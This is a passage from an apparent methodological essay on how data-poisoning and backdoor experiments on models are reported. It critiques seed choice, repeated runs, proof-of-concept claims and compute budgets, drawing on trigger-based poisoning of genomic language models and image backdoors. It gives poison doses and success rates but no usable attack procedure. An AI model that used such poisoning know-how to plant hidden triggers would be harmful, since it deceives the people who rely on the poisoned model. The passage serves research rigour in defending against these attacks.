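Koilakos and colleagues also used fixed seeds to match their clean and poisoned models. Both models start from the same weights and see the same sequences in the same order, except where a poisoned sequence replaces a clean one. This is a good design for showing that the poison caused the payload, because nothing else differs between the models, but it doesn't show how much the necessary dose would change with another seed. The paper reports that one trigger needed less poison than another on both Evo 2 and GENERator, which used different seeds. But if the ranking of the triggers were random, the two models would still agree half of the time. The triggers also had different payloads, which may explain the difference.

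The one experiment they repeated took much less compute. It used no trigger. Instead, they flipped the labels of variants in one region of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, before training a small classifier. They ran it with ten seeds, which determined which labels to flip. Flipping every label in the region had the largest effect, lowering the classifier's score there from 0.849 to 0.415, where 0.5 is chance. Every seed flips the same labels at that level, so the repeats can't show how much the result depends on the choice of labels. They can at the intermediate levels, from 10% to 80%, where the seeds select different labels.

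Authors can publish a list of five seeds and run every method with all five, which makes each run repeatable and shows how much the results vary between seeds.

### The proof-of-concept objection

A paper meant only to show that an attack is possible doesn't need ten seeds, because one successful run proves it. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider such papers valuable because they help researchers understand the threat from large unchecked datasets.

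A paper that claims only that an attack is possible still needs a table of training settings, because its result covers only the conditions of the run. Success on a model trained without augmentation, or on one that happened to see the poison last, doesn't show that the attack works on models trained differently. Many papers also make broader claims, such as that a new attack beats an old one, that a certain amount of poison is enough, or that the attack works across models. A comparison needs repeated runs of both attacks. A claim that some dose is enough needs repeated runs at that dose, unless "enough" means only that it worked once.

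The objection to repeated runs is strongest for expensive models, where a single demonstration may be all that anyone can afford and may still be important. In that case, authors can write "250 documents backdoored this model" rather than "250 documents backdoor models of this size", which is also a prediction about the next run.

### The cost objection

Limited computing power is a better reason for reporting few runs, since each triggerless trial trains a new victim. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe their 100 trials as a compromise between thoroughness and practicality. They cut this to 25 for victims trained from scratch on TinyImageNet and used few victim networks, so that researchers with modest computers could use the benchmark.

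Several of the practices, including the table of settings, the poison count and the list of individual results, require no extra computation. Others use the same amount of computation but put it where it is more useful. Koilakos and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 at nine poison levels. The trigger worked 12% of the time at the 5% level and 76% at 10%, and the five levels from 15% to 100% gave success rates between 88% and 99.6%. Moving three of those five runs to the interval between 5% and 10% would have shown the shape of the transition, or its spread across seeds, with the same number of runs. They also generated ten continuations for each of 50 test prompts, which measured each model precisely but couldn't show how a second model trained at the same level would behave.

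Researchers can free up compute for repeated runs by using less of it to search for victim settings. Lachnit and Karame found that a genetic search gave nearly the same results as trying every combination, with about half the compute. They also cut the training after the attack from 4,000 rounds to 1,000 and the attack itself from 200 rounds to 100, after earlier experiments showed that the shorter attack was long enough for ASR to peak. Using a published recipe with a known clean accuracy can remove the need for a search.

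A budget of 12 training runs is enough for a useful report on a data-only backdoor. Suppose that the authors want to claim success with 400 poisoned images:

| Runs | Poison count | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 | Tuned for clean accuracy |
| 4 | 400 | The same |
| 3 | 400 | One standard alternative |

Every run gets new weights, a new data order, new poisoned samples and a new target class. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends this kind of joint randomization, which is the right choice when there are too few runs to separate the sources of variance. The runs would produce a rough curve and five results at 400 images. If all five succeed, the lower bound on the chance of success is 55%. The three runs on the alternative victim are too few to estimate its ASR well, but they would probably reveal a collapse like the one that augmentation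 caused in the clean-label attack.

When even 12 runs are too many, authors can measure the spread in a smaller model's transition range and train the large model once. The spread may not transfer, since the transition range moves with model size, as it did between Lelle's 1.5B and 7B models. The authors therefore still need some evidence that their one large run lies outside the large model's range. The check that takes the least compute is a second large run with half as much poison. If it also reaches a high ASR, the original result is probably on the flat part of the curve.
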